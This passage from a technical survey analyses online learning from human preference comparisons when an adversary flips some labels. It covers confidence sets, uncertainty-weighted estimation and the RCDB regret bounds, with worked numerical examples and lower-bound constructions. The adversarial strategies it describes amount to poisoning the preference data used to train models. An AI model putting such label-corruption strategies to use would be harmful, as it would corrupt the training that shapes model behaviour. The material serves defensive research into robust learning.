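- 1,900 if it is √η;
- 4,200 if it is η^(1/4).

An offline learner incurs the √η loss once, in its final policy, but an online learner incurs it in every round, so its total loss grows as √(CT). The best online bounds have a corruption term proportional to C, which would be 100 here.

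Replacing the offline method with an ordinary online one does not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues prove that an optimistic learner that treats all feedback as genuine can have higher regret than necessary. Their proof uses a one-step problem with a link function that is linear near zero, so corrupted preferences behave exactly like corrupted numerical rewards.

Reapplying an offline method as new data arrive can still help when the errors are not chosen to influence what the learner does next. In simulated robot-control tasks, Bukharin and colleagues repeatedly collected new behaviour with the current policy, generated noisy labels for it and refitted the reward. Policies trained with R3M had a higher average return than ordinarily trained ones in 26 of 27 combinations of task and noise, though many differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Some of the noise was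 severe, flipping labels on the pairs with the largest reward gaps. But none of the flips were chosen to influence which behaviour the robot would try next, so these results are little evidence of how well R3M would work against an adversary who chose them that way.

### What an online learner can do that an offline one cannot

The 100 flips in the offline example were harmless only because all 1,000 comparisons concerned the same pair. Suppose instead that only 5 of the 1,000 comparisons include the best response. An attacker with η = 1% can rewrite ten comparisons, enough to corrupt all five. If the dataset doesn't include the best response, no offline method can learn that it is best, even if every label is correct. Coverage assumptions exclude both cases, but someone given a dataset often cannot check whether these assumptions hold, because they refer to a good policy that nobody knows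 yet.

An online learner can request the missing comparisons. If it has only five labels for a promising response, it can ask for 500 more. An adversary with ten flips left can then change the response's win rate by only about two percentage points. The regret bound of Di and colleagues therefore depends on the number of features and the slope of the link function, and has no term for dataset coverage. Weng and colleagues replace their offline coverage factor with one for the best dataset anyone could collect for the given policy class.

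To use this advantage, the learner must give up the pessimism of the offline methods. A pessimistic learner would count response B in the earlier example as 0.7 worse than the favourite A, and would stay with A. That is prudent with a fixed dataset, but online the learner would never find out whether B is better. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online* (2025) therefore combines robustness to corruption with pessimism for offline data and optimism for online data.

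A designer can also reuse an offline method by separating data collection from action. The learner spends n rounds on a well-covered dataset, filters it as a whole and then keeps the resulting policy. If each collection round costs 1, the adversary spends its whole budget during collection and the offline rate is linear, the total loss is about

n + (T − n)(1/√n + C/n),

again without constants. For T = 10,000 and C = 100, the best choice is n ≈ 1,100, with a loss of about 2,200. A bound of √T + C would be 200. The offline guarantee does survive in this design, at roughly eleven times the regret.

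Online learning is therefore harder when the measure is regret and the adversary can concentrate a fixed budget wherever it chooses. A company that pays annotators and cares only about the final policy avoids this difficulty, because it can gather a balanced dataset and filter it before anyone uses the model. For the final policy, Weng and colleagues' online and offline bounds have the same form, a statistical term plus a term linear in η.

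The online adversary is weaker in one respect. It must decide whether to flip each label before later labels exist, whereas the offline attacker that Mandal and colleagues study sees the complete dataset first.

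## Building confidence sets that survive false labels

False labels can push the true reward out of an optimistic learner's confidence set. To prevent this, Di and colleagues modify a standard construction by enlarging the set to allow for C false labels and limiting each label's influence so that a small enlargement is enough.

### The set when every label is honest

Let φ_i = φ(x_i,a_i) − φ(x_i,b_i) be the difference between the features of the two responses in round i. Its length is at most 2. Let y_i be the true label and p_i = σ(φ_i·θ) the probability that it is 1. Before round t, the learner estimates θ by regularised maximum likelihood, which means finding the vector θ̂_t that solves

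λθ̂_t + [σ(φ_1·θ̂_t) − y_1]φ_1 + … + [σ(φ_{t−1}·θ̂_t) − y_{t−1}]φ_{t−1} = 0.

Each bracket is the difference between a predicted win probability and the label. The constant λ > 0 weights the penalty that pulls the estimate towards zero.

The estimate is accurate in directions that the learner has explored and poor in the others. The design matrix keeps track of this:

Σ_t = λI + κ(φ_1φ_1ᵀ + … + φ_{t−1}φ_{t−1}ᵀ),

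where I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty of a comparison φ is

u_t(φ) = √(φᵀ Σ_t⁻¹ φ),

which many papers write as the norm of φ in Σ⁻¹. In the toy example, φ = (0.6, −0.3), B = 2 and κ = 0.018. With λ = 1, the uncertainty of this comparison is 0.67 before any data arrive and 0.22 after 1,000 comparisons of the same pair. The perpendicular comparison (0.3, 0.6) still has uncertainty 0.67, because those 1,000 labels contain no information about it.

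The confidence set contains every parameter vector v that satisfies

√((v − θ̂_t)ᵀ Σ_t (v − θ̂_t)) ≤ β.

The confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimate, narrow in well-explored directions and wide in the others. If it contains θ, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that the estimated reward gap of any pair is off by at most β·u_t(φ), the radius times the uncertainty. The remaining task is to find a valid β.

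### One bound for every round

Let e_i = y_i − p_i be the noise in round i, and let S_t = e_1φ_1 + … + e_{t−1}φ_{t−1} be the total effect of the noise before round t on the estimating equation. If all the pairs were fixed in advance, S_t would be a sum of independent terms, and a standard bound for a fixed sample would apply. Online, the pairs depend on earlier labels, so the terms are generally dependent and that bound does not apply.

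Suppose a learner drops the toy pair if b wins the first three comparisons, and otherwise continues. With uncorrupted labels, b wins all three about 4% of the time, but whenever the learner stops after three labels, b has won all three. The sample size therefore depends on the labels, and a bound for a fixed sample of three doesn't account for this. Repeated checking causes a related problem. If a learner recomputes an ordinary 95% interval after every label, at least one interval will almost surely miss the true value in a long enough run.

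Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, report that several earlier papers made mistakes because they overlooked the dependence between rounds. They proved a self-normalised inequality that allows for it. Applied to labels, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round t at once,

u_t(S_t) ≤ (s/√κ) · √(log(det Σ_t / λ^d) + 2 log(1/δ)).

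Here s measures the spread of the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The determinant of Σ_t grows as the learner collects data, but its logarithm is at most of order d log t. The term "self-normalised" means that the same vectors φ_i determine both the sum and the matrix used to measure it. The factor 1/√κ appears because Σ_t weights each comparison by κ.

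The inequality requires only that the learner fixes φ_i before the noise e_i arises, and that e_i has mean zero given everything that happened earlier. The learner may choose φ_i by any rule. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) contains a short proof, which is easiest to follow with κ = s = 1:

1. Fix a direction h and define M_t(h) = exp(h·S_t − ½hᵀ(Σ_t − λI)h). This works like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the noise leans towards h. Since the noise has mean zero, no round raises the expected capital, whichever pair the learner picks.
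2. Average M_t(h) over directions h drawn from a normal distribution with covariance I/λ. The average is √(λ^d/det Σ_t) · exp(½u_t(S_t)²), and its expected value is still at most 1.
3. Stop at the first round in which this average exceeds 1/δ. Its expected value is at most 1 even at that moment, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it ever gets there is at most δ. Rearranging "the average is at most 1/δ" gives the bound.

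The third step covers all rounds without dividing δ among them. For numerical rewards with d = 10, action vectors of length at most 1, λ = s = 1 and δ = 5%, the noise part of the new radius after 10,000 rounds is about 11, compared with about 500 for each of two earlier bounds that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list. Covering every round explains little of this difference, since extending one of the earlier bounds from a single round to all rounds raises it by only 9%.

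Ni and Lai apply the inequality with s = 1, as do Di and colleagues. However, s = 1/2 is also valid, because the noise in a label always lies in an interval of length 1. Using this value halves this part of the radius without invalidating the confidence set.

### Where the false labels enter

Let o_i be the label that the learner receives, which differs from y_i in at most C rounds. The learner also gives each comparison a weight w_i between 0 and 1, both in the estimating equation and in Σ_t. Setting every w_i to 1 gives the unweighted method. The left side of the estimating equation, evaluated at the true parameter, is called the score. It splits into three parts:

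- regularisation: λθ;
- honest noise: minus the sum of w_i(y_i − p_i)φ_i over all past rounds;
- corruption: minus the sum of w_i(o_i − y_i)φ_i over the flipped rounds.

The honest noise includes the true labels of the flipped rounds, even though the learner never sees them. Including them is essential against a strong adversary. If the adversary flips every vote for a in the first 20 rounds, the unflipped rounds contain only votes for b, so their noise does not have mean zero. The noise in the true labels over all 20 rounds does have mean zero, because the adversary acts after those labels are drawn.

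A small score implies a small estimation error. The score would be zero at the estimate, and between θ and θ̂_t it changes at least as fast as Σ_t prescribes, because the slope of σ is at least κ. Hence

√((θ̂_t − θ)ᵀ Σ_t (θ̂_t − θ)) ≤ u_t(score at θ),

and the radius only has to cover the sizes of the three parts. Regularisation contributes at most √λ·B, and the self-normalised inequality bounds the honest noise.

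Di and colleagues' version of this step has a gap because they assume the slope bound κ only for parameter vectors of length at most B. The solution of the estimating equation can be longer, and the slope may then be smaller than κ. Ni and Lai avoid the problem by searching for the estimate only among allowed parameter vectors. The estimating equation may have no exact solution in that set, but the conditions for a constrained minimum lead to the same inequality. Implementations should restrict the estimate in the same way.

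### How large the corrupted part can get

Without weights, the simplest bound adds up the largest possible effect of each flip. A feature difference has length at most 2 and Σ_t is at least λI, so each flip contributes at most 2/√λ, and C flips at most 2C/√λ. With d = 10, B = 1, λ = 1, κ = 0.105 and C = 100, this bound is 200, far more than the other two parts together.

He and colleagues call the corresponding bound for numerical rewards crude. It is crude because every flipped comparison also enters Σ_t, which reduces the influence of flips in the same direction. Accounting for this gives a second ceiling of √(C/κ), or 31 in the example. An adversary can come close to this ceiling. If the data consist only of 100 flips, ten in each of ten perpendicular directions, and the flips in each direction all push the same way, the corrupted part is about 28.

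The lower ceiling still grows with C. With 1,000 flips it is 98.

### Limiting the influence of each label

Di and colleagues set the weight to

w_i = min(1, χ/u_i(φ_i)).

A comparison with uncertainty below the threshold χ has full weight. Above the threshold, the weight falls in proportion as the uncertainty rises, so w_i·u_i(φ_i) never exceeds χ. The corrupted part is then at most χC, as three lines show:

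u_t(sum of w_i(o_i − y_i)φ_i over flipped rounds)

- ≤ sum of w_i·u_t(φ_i) over flipped rounds, by the triangle inequality, since each flip changes a label by 1;
- ≤ sum of w_i·u_i(φ_i) over flipped rounds, since later data never increase the uncertainty of a comparison;
- ≤ χC, since each term is at most χ and there are at most C of them.

This argument is deterministic, so it holds on every run and for every pattern of flips, including one chosen with full knowledge of the weights. The confidence set can fail only because of ordinary label noise.

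Lemma 5.1 of Di and colleagues combines the three parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains θ in every round up to T if its radius is

β = √λ·B + χC + √(d·log((1 + 2T/λ)/δ)/κ).

The choice χ = √d/(C√κ) makes χC equal to √(d/κ) whatever C is. In the example, χ is 0.098 and the corrupted part is at most 9.8, compared with 200 under the crude bound and 31 under the better one. With T = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the full radius is 1 + 9.8 + 35 ≈ 46.

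He and colleagues introduced this weight for linear contextual bandits with numerical rewards. Statisticians had long used weighted regression, and earlier bandit methods weighted observations by the inverse of their noise variance, or gave older observations less weight when the environment was changing. He and colleagues based the weight on uncertainty instead. Their radius has the same three parts without the factor 1/√κ, because no link function flattens the observations. An older approach reduced every action's uncertainty by selecting the same actions repeatedly, but this requires a fixed set of actions and fails when the prompt changes each round.

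### What the weights cost

The weights discount honest labels as well as false ones. In the example, a comparison of length 2 in an unexplored direction has uncertainty 2, so its weight is 0.098/2, or about 5%. After 100 comparisons in that direction, the weighted learner is only as certain as an unweighted learner would be after about seven.

The weight rises as data accumulate and reaches 1 after roughly 2C²/d comparisons in the same direction, or about 1,900 here. With ten directions to explore equally, that would take about 19,000 rounds, so no comparison in a run of 10,000 rounds would receive full weight. The total loss of information by the time the weight reaches 1 is moderate, since the weighted learner has needed about twice as many comparisons as an unweighted one to reach the same certainty.

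The table combines both effects. Since B = 1, two rewards never differ by more than 2, so a margin of error of 2 around an estimated gap of zero excludes no possible gap. The last column shows how many comparisons of length 2 in one direction are needed to bring the margin below 2.

| Method | Corrupted part | Radius β | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary, no weights | 0 | 36 | 3,100 |
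| C = 100, with weights | 9.8 | 46 | 5,900 |
| C = 100, no weights, ceiling √(C/κ) | 31 | 67 | 10,700 |
| C = 100, no weights, ceiling 2C/√λ | 200 | 236 | over 130,000 |

Weighting is clearly worthwhile here, but it improves on the better unweighted bound by a factor of about two, not twenty. The unweighted baseline in Ni and Lai's simulations uses the cruder bound, which makes weighting look better than it would against a baseline using the tighter bound.

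The first row shows that the constants are pessimistic even without an adversary. If we use the determinant itself, as Ni and Lai do, and set s = 1/2, the noise part falls from 35 to at most 12.6, and the weighted learner needs about 2,200 comparisons instead of 5,900.

A larger threshold χ discounts the data less but lets corruption have a larger effect. Ni and Lai choose χ so that the corrupted part is as large as the noise part, including logarithmic factors. In this example, that rule would make χ about 24 and the weights up to two and a half times as large. When C = 0, the learner needs no threshold and every weight is 1.

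### Why the weight must come before the label

The self-normalised inequality requires the learner to fix the vector w_iφ_i before the noise e_i arises. Ni and Lai set out the order of events explicitly:

1. The learner chooses a policy from its past data and observes the resulting trajectory.
2. It computes the uncertainty of the comparison and fixes the weight.
3. A person produces the true label, with fresh randomness.
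4. The adversary sees the label and decides whether to flip it.
5. The learner receives the result and updates its estimate.

If the weight depended on the label, even honest labels could mislead the learner. Suppose that, in the toy example, the learner gives full weight to votes for a and half weight to votes for b because they look suspicious. With no adversary, the weighted win rate of a rises from 65% to 79%, and the estimated reward gap rises from 0.6 to 1.3. More data would not correct this, because the weighted noise no longer has mean zero. The offline trimming method of Mandal and colleagues, which discards improbable labels, depends on the labels in the same way, so the self-normalised inequality does not cover it.

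In Di and colleagues' pseudocode, the learner sets the weight after it receives the label. This is harmless because the formula uses only the features and earlier weights.

Past flips affect the current weight because they influence which pairs the learner has chosen. Ni and Lai therefore condition on the complete history, including the hidden true labels, the flips and any random choices the adversary made. Given this history, the next true label is still a fresh draw with probability p_i, so the inequality applies even though the learner's behaviour depends on false data.

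### Replacing the worst-case slope

The design matrix counts every comparison as if it had the smallest slope, κ, although most comparisons are more informative. When two responses are equally good, the Bradley-Terry slope is 1/4, which is 2.4 times κ for B = 1 and more than 5,000 times κ for B = 5.

Di and colleagues have a second method, for the Bradley-Terry link only, which uses a better estimate of the slope. It first builds the ellipsoid of Lemma 5.1, which limits the size of the true reward gap for each comparison to at most the estimated gap plus the margin of error. The slope at this limit is a lower bound for the true slope, because the curve flattens as the gap grows. The method then builds a second ellipsoid that weights each comparison by its own slope bound, or by κ if that is larger.

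The second ellipsoid's radius has an extra factor of 1 + 4B, which also multiplies the allowance χC. This factor is 5 for B = 1 and 21 for B = 5, so the refinement is useful mainly when B is large and 1/κ is enormous. The refinement also does not help at the start, when the margins are wide and the safe slope is still κ.

### Several sets for an unknown amount of corruption

All of these radii require a value for C. For numerical rewards, *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) avoids this requirement by maintaining several confidence sets, each built for a different amount of corruption. When C is known, its method instead adds C√d to the radius, which is 316 in the example. The method weights observations by noise variance, which does not limit the effect of a false reward.

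When C is unknown, the learner randomly assigns each round to one of about log₂(2T) levels, or 15 levels for T = 10,000. It chooses level ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), except that level 1 also gets the small remaining probability. Higher levels get fewer rounds and therefore less corruption. With C = 100, level 7 gets about 78 of the 10,000 rounds, and the expected corruption in those rounds is 100/128, or less than 1. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every level with 2^ℓ ≥ C has only a logarithmic amount of corruption.

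The confidence set for each level ℓ is the intersection of two ellipsoids. One uses all the data and allows for total corruption of 2^ℓ. The other uses only that level's data and allows for the small amount of corruption that should reach it. If the two don't overlap, the learner uses the set of the next level up. In each round, the learner draws a level at random and acts optimistically within that level's set.

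For C = 100, the sets from level 7 upwards contain the truth with high probability, but in about 98% of rounds the learner draws a lower level, whose set may not contain it. Zhao and colleagues can still bound the damage, because the learner draws level 7 often enough for its data to limit the errors of the lower levels. Their regret bound has a factor of C², compared with a factor of C when their learner knows C.

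The random division also assumes a weaker adversary, which fixes the false rewards of all actions before the learner draws a level. A strong adversary that could recognise the level from the chosen action would save its budget for level 7, where 100 corruptions are enough to falsify all 78 rounds.

### Sets for nonlinear rewards

Ye and colleagues (2022) extended uncertainty weighting to nonlinear rewards in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits and Markov Decision Processes*. A nonlinear reward has no design matrix, so they measure uncertainty by disagreement between candidate functions. Take two functions that nearly agree on all past data. If they can still differ widely on a new action, that action is uncertain. In formula, the uncertainty is the largest value, over pairs of candidates f and g, of

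|f(new) − g(new)| / √(λ + weighted sum of (f − g)² over past data).

For linear functions this is essentially the old u_t(φ).

The argument for the corrupted part also still holds. Let D² be λ plus the weighted squared difference between the estimate and the truth on past data. In a weighted least-squares fit, corruption can raise D² by at most twice the sum of |c_i|·w_i·|estimate − truth|, where c_i is the change to the reward in round i. The weight keeps w_i·|estimate − truth| below χD, so the increase is at most 2χC·D. Dividing by D gives an allowance of order χC, as before.

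This generality makes the problem harder both statistically and computationally. The noise part of the radius grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, suitably counted when there are infinitely many. To compute each weight, the learner must search over pairs of functions, whereas for a linear reward it only needs to evaluate a quadratic form.

Like Zhao and colleagues, Ye and colleagues assume numerical rewards. We can adapt the confidence set to comparisons by having the candidate functions predict win probabilities. Each uncorrupted label is then 0 or 1, with a mean equal to the true win probability, and a flip is a corruption of size 1. Converting errors in win probabilities back into errors in rewards can multiply them by up to 1/κ.

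## Choosing comparisons and bounding the regret

Di and colleagues build their confidence set into a complete learning algorithm, which they call RCDB (robust contextual dueling bandits). With high probability its regret is at most of order

d√T/κ + dC/κ,

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, and the second is the cost of the false labels.

### One round of RCDB

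Write r̂(a) = θ̂_t·φ(x_t,a) for the estimated reward of response a. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner fits θ̂_t to all the weighted labels it has received so far.
2. It reads the prompt, computes r̂(a) + r̂(b) + β·u_t(φ(x_t,a) − φ(x_t,b)) for every pair of responses, and shows the pair with the highest score.
3. It receives the label, which the adversary may have flipped.
4. It gives the comparison the weight w_t = min(1, χ/u_t(φ_t)) and adds it to the data.

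The last term of the score is the uncertainty bonus. It depends on the difference between the two feature vectors because a label provides information only about that difference.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, suppose the estimated rewards are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the bonus is 0.5 for A and B, 0.3 for A and C, and 0.6 for B and C. Comparing A with B then scores 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3. Showing A twice scores 2.0, because a response compared with itself has no bonus. Every pair that includes C scores 1.6 or less. The learner therefore compares A with B, and the bonus for that pair shrinks as labels arrive. If the estimates stay the same, the learner switches to showing A twice once the bonus falls below 0.2, because B can then no longer plausibly be better than A.

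Di and colleagues took this selection rule from earlier work on duels without an adversary. RCDB adds the weights and the allowance for false labels in β. With k responses, the learner must score about k² pairs, each requiring on the order of d² operations. For sixteen candidate responses and ten features, that is about 25,000 operations, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to generate the text. However, regret then measures the loss relative to the best of the sixteen candidates, not the best possible response. For very large or infinite sets of responses, Di and colleagues assume that a solver can find the best pair.

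### The regret of a single round

The proof starts with one round and assumes that the confidence set contains the true parameter. Let m(a,b) = β·u_t(φ(x_t,a) − φ(x_t,b)) be the margin of error for the reward gap between a and b. For the best response a* and the first chosen response a_t,

r(a*) − r(a_t) ≤ r̂(a*) − r̂(a_t) + m(a*,a_t).

The learner could have shown a* with a_t, but it showed a_t with b_t, so the second pair scored at least as high. Cancelling r̂(a_t) from both scores leaves

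r̂(a*) + m(a*,a_t) ≤ r̂(b_t) + m(a_t,b_t).

Together, the two inequalities give

r(a*) − r(a_t) ≤ r̂(b_t) − r̂(a_t) + m(a_t,b_t).

The same argument with a_t and b_t exchanged bounds r(a*) − r(b_t) by r̂(a_t) − r̂(b_t) + m(a_t,b_t). When we add the two bounds, the estimated rewards cancel:

regret in round t ≤ 2β·u_t(φ_t).

In the example, the regret from comparing A with B is at most 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. This bound depends only on the learner's uncertainty about the pair it showed, not on its uncertainty about a*, which it may never have tried.

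If the learner compares a response with itself, the uncertainty is zero, so the regret must be zero too. RCDB therefore settles on a response only if it is the best one. The rule that drops a response after ten losses can settle on a worse one.

### How much uncertainty a run can contain

The total regret is at most 2β times the sum of the uncertainties over all rounds. The elliptical potential lemma, which Di and colleagues take from Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, limits that sum. In words, a learner cannot keep making comparisons it is very uncertain about, because each one reduces the uncertainty in its direction and there are only d independent directions. In symbols,

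sum over all rounds of min(1, κw_t·u_t(φ_t)²) ≤ 2d·ln(1 + 4κT/(dλ)).

The proof uses the determinant of the design matrix Σ_t, which measures how much information the learner has across all directions. Each new comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + κw_t·u_t(φ_t)², so an uncertain comparison increases it a lot. The determinant starts at λ^d and cannot exceed (λ + 4κT/d)^d after T rounds, so taking logarithms bounds the sum of ln(1 + κw_t·u_t(φ_t)²). The lemma then follows because min(1, z) ≤ 2·ln(1 + z).

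With d = 10, κ = 0.105 and λ = 1, the right-hand side is 121 for T = 10,000 and 213 for T = 1,000,000, so the bound on the total squared uncertainty less than doubles when the run is a hundred times as long.

### Full-weight and reduced-weight rounds

The lemma bounds squared uncertainties, but regret depends on the uncertainties themselves. The weight determines how the proof gets from one to the other. The estimates below omit constants and logarithms, so β is of order √(d/κ).

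In rounds with full weight (w_t = 1), the lemma bounds the sum of the squared uncertainties by order d/κ. There are at most T such rounds, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality their uncertainties add up to at most order √(dT/κ). Multiplying by β gives a bound of order d√T/κ.

In rounds with reduced weight, w_t·u_t(φ_t) equals χ exactly. Hence

u_t(φ_t) = w_t·u_t(φ_t)²/χ,

and the right-hand side is already a squared uncertainty, so the proof doesn't need the Cauchy-Schwarz step that introduces √T. By the lemma, the uncertainties in these rounds add up to at most d/(χκ). Multiplying by β and inserting χ = √d/(C√κ) gives dC/κ.

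He et al. first used this argument in the setting of numerical rewards. They also considered a simpler way to handle the reduced-weight rounds, which replaces every weight with the smallest one. This gives a term of order √(dT)/χ, and since χ is proportional to 1/C, C multiplies √T again.

Every round in a run can have reduced weight, as in the previous section's example with C = 100 and T = 10,000, but the combined regret of these rounds is still at most of order dC/κ.

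The threshold χ balances the two kinds of round. A larger χ increases the √T term through β, and a smaller χ increases the C term. A threshold ten times larger than the one above would make the √T term about 5.5 times as large and the C term a little over half as large. A threshold ten times smaller would swap these two factors.

The bound improves when the best response is always better than every other response by at least Δ. Any round with nonzero regret then has regret at least Δ, so its regret is at most its squared regret divided by Δ, and the lemma applies without the factor √T. For numerical rewards, He and colleagues obtain a bound of order d²/Δ + dC. With d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the first term is 1,000 for any number of rounds, whereas d√T is 10,000 after a million rounds. Language models can usually produce many responses that are almost as good as the best one, so Δ would be close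 to zero and this bound would not help.

### Why the two costs add instead of multiplying

Without weights, the proof multiplies the whole radius β by √(dT/κ), so any allowance for corruption in β is multiplied by √T. For numerical rewards, the enlarged radius of Zhao and colleagues gives a regret bound of order dC√T when C is known. With weights, the allowance χC is no larger than the part of the radius that covers honest noise, so it does not change the order of the √T term. The false labels then add to the regret bound only through the rounds with reduced weight.

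The table shows the corruption term this gives for duels under the three allowances for corruption from the previous section. It uses d = 10, κ = 0.105 and C = 100, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Allowance for corruption in the radius | Corruption term | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights, crude ceiling of order C | C√(dT/κ) | 98,000 | 980,000 |
| No weights, ceiling √(C/κ) | √(dCT)/κ | 30,000 | 300,000 |
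| Weights, χC | dC/κ | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Largest possible regret | 4T | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |

Even with the tighter ceiling, the unweighted learner's corruption term grows with √T, while the weighted learner's does not grow at all.

The difference determines how many false labels a learner can tolerate. With √T false labels, the crude unweighted bound already grows in proportion to T, while the additive bound is only about twice the uncorrupted bound.

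*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes the additive form as a standard benchmark for bandit algorithms of this kind. Ni and Lai preserve it for trajectories, and Oh preserves it when labels also arrive late. Oh's bound is of order d(√T + C + D), where D is the mean delay, or the square root of the total delay if an adversary controls the timing. Corruption and delay contribute separate terms to this bound, although late labels might be expected to make corruption worse, because each false label has more influence while the learner has little other data.

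### Reading the bound in numbers

For d = 10, κ = 0.105, T = 10,000 and C = 100, each term of the RCDB bound is about 9,500, and their sum is nearly half of the largest possible regret, 40,000. After a million rounds with the same C, the terms are about 95,000 and 9,500, and their sum is less than 3% of the maximum of 4,000,000. Each additional flip in the budget adds d/κ ≈ 95 to the bound, about the regret from 24 rounds of the worst possible choices.

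These figures show how the bound scales, but they are not guarantees, because they omit the constants and logarithms. Di and colleagues' proof ends with an explicit inequality that, for λ = 1, δ = 5% and C = 100, gives a bound of about 2.3 million at T = 10,000, nearly sixty times the largest possible regret. The bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about six million rounds, so the theorem gives no usable limit for an operator who plans to collect 10,000 labels. The actual regret may be far smaller, since every step of the proof assumes the worst case.

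### What happens when rewards differ more

The slope of the Bradley-Terry (sigmoid) link is p(1 − p), where p is the preference probability, so κ equals p(1 − p) at the most one-sided preference the model allows. As B rises from 1 to 5, that preference rises from 88% to 99.995%, and κ falls from 0.105 to 0.000045. A 99% preference requires B = 2.3, which gives κ = 0.0099.

Assuming B = 1 is restrictive for language models, because it implies that at least 12% of people would choose the worse response in any comparison, even if it were gibberish. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that in practice one response often wins almost every time, which requires a large reward range.

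At B = 5, the term d√T/κ is about 22 million after 10,000 rounds, while the largest possible regret, 4BT, is 200,000. Even ignoring constants, the term falls below 4BT only after about 120 million rounds, compared with 570 rounds at B = 1.

Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the factor 1/κ for every link function. Their proof uses a link whose slope is κ even between equally good responses. The sigmoid, by contrast, has slope 1/4 between such responses, which are the ones a successful learner compares most often.

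### RCDB-S: using the local slope

Di and colleagues' second algorithm, RCDB-S, uses this. It selects pairs by the same score as RCDB but bases the bonus on the second ellipsoid from the previous section. That ellipsoid multiplies each comparison's contribution by v_t, the slope at its largest plausible reward gap, instead of κ.

In the full-weight rounds, the uncertainties now add up to at most √d times the square root of the sum of 1/v_t. If every v_t were equal to κ, that sum would be T/κ and nothing would improve. But v_t can be small for only two reasons:

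- The two responses differ greatly in reward. The round's regret is at least as large as that difference, so a learner with low regret has few such rounds.
- The learner is very uncertain about the pair. The elliptical potential lemma limits how often that can happen.

With R for the total regret, Di and colleagues' proof shows that the sum of 1/v_t is at most about

4T + R/κ + β√(dT)/κ^1.5,

up to constants and logarithms in the last two terms. The 4 is the reciprocal of the sigmoid's steepest slope. R now appears on both sides of the regret bound, in the form R ≤ a√R + b. This implies R ≤ a² + 2b, so R can be eliminated from the right-hand side. The resulting regret bound is of order

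dB^1.5·√T + dBC/κ + d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ).

The √T term no longer contains κ, so it grows polynomially with B instead of exponentially. But the bound gains an additive term in 1/κ², which does not depend on T or C. This term covers an initial period when the learner still compares responses of very different quality, for which the slope can be close to κ.

The table compares the terms for d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and C = 100, again without constants or logarithms.

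| Term | B = 1 | B = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| RCDB, √T term | 95,000 | 220 million |
| RCDB, corruption term | 9,500 | 22 million |
| RCDB-S, √T term | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| RCDB-S, corruption term | 9,500 | 110 million |
| RCDB-S, additive term | 10,000 | 1.2 trillion |
| Largest possible regret | 4 million | 20 million |

The leading term of RCDB-S exceeds its additive term once √T is larger than d√B(1/κ² + B/κ). That takes about a million rounds for B = 1 and about 10²⁰ for B = 5, which is far more comparisons than anyone could collect.

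RCDB-S can have a smaller bound than RCDB before that point. At B = 1, its bound becomes smaller after roughly 14,000 rounds and is less than a third of RCDB's after a million. At B = 5, it becomes smaller only after about 3 × 10¹³ rounds. Removing 1/κ from the √T term helps most when B is large, but the additive term also does the most harm then. The constants in the proof make the wait longer, because they multiply the additive term by 10,000 and the leading term by 150. With those constants and the logarithms included, the leading term exceeds the additive term only after about 30 trillion rounds, even at B = 1. The theorem therefore shows that the long-run growth rate need not depend exponentially on B, but it gives no practical guarantee for large B.

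Two later results suggest that the additive term could be smaller. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* presents the first algorithm for online RLHF without an adversary whose data requirement does not grow exponentially with the reward range. Kim, Lee and Yun (2026) include an adversary in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*. In their setting, which covers logistic bandits, the leading term depends on the slope at the best action, and the additive term is of order d²/κ instead of d²/κ². If a bound of order d√T + d²/κ held for duels at B = 5, the leading term would dominate after about 5 × 10¹⁰ rounds instead of 10²⁰. The result doesn't transfer directly, however, because their learner picks one action per round and, for logistic bandits, they measure regret in success probability instead of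 reward.

### Why κ stays in the corruption term

Local slopes help in the √T term because a good learner spends most rounds where the curve is steep. But Di and colleagues explain that a strong adversary sees each pair and can save its flips for comparisons where the slope is close to κ.

A flip does the most damage there because honest votes for the worse response are so rare. At B = 5 and the largest reward gap, honest people choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a single false vote for it adds as many wins as 22,000 honest comparisons would on average. When two responses are equally good, both get many honest votes, so one false vote matters much less.

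Kim and colleagues show that an adversary can also do harm by making a bad option look even worse. In their example, the learner chooses between a safe option that succeeds half the time and a bad one that rarely succeeds. If the bad one succeeds once in 150 attempts, an adversary with a budget of 100 can erase every success for about 15,000 attempts. The learner then sees only failures from the bad option, which push its estimate for that option far down the flat part of the curve. There, the algorithm treats each further failure as almost uninformative, so its confidence set hardly shrinks. The set still includes parameters under which the bad option is better, so the optimistic learner keeps choosing it.

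In this example, the regret of Kim and colleagues' algorithm is at least of order C/κ, so a better analysis of it could not remove κ from the corruption term. They leave open whether a different algorithm could reduce that term to dC in their setting.

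## Lower limits and the unknown corruption level

RCDB's regret bound has two parts, one from learning and one from false labels. Di and colleagues prove that in the worst case no learner can avoid either. Their construction for the false labels also shows why the second part grows with the number of features d as well as with the budget C.

### Hiding the best of ten responses

Suppose there are d responses, one with reward 1/4 and the others with reward 0. The link is linear, σ(z) = 1/2 + z, so the best response wins 75% of its comparisons with the others, and every other comparison is a coin flip. The adversary knows which response is best and replaces the label with a coin flip the first C times the learner shows it. Until the adversary has used all C corruptions, every label is a coin flip whichever response is best, so the learner has no information about which one it is.

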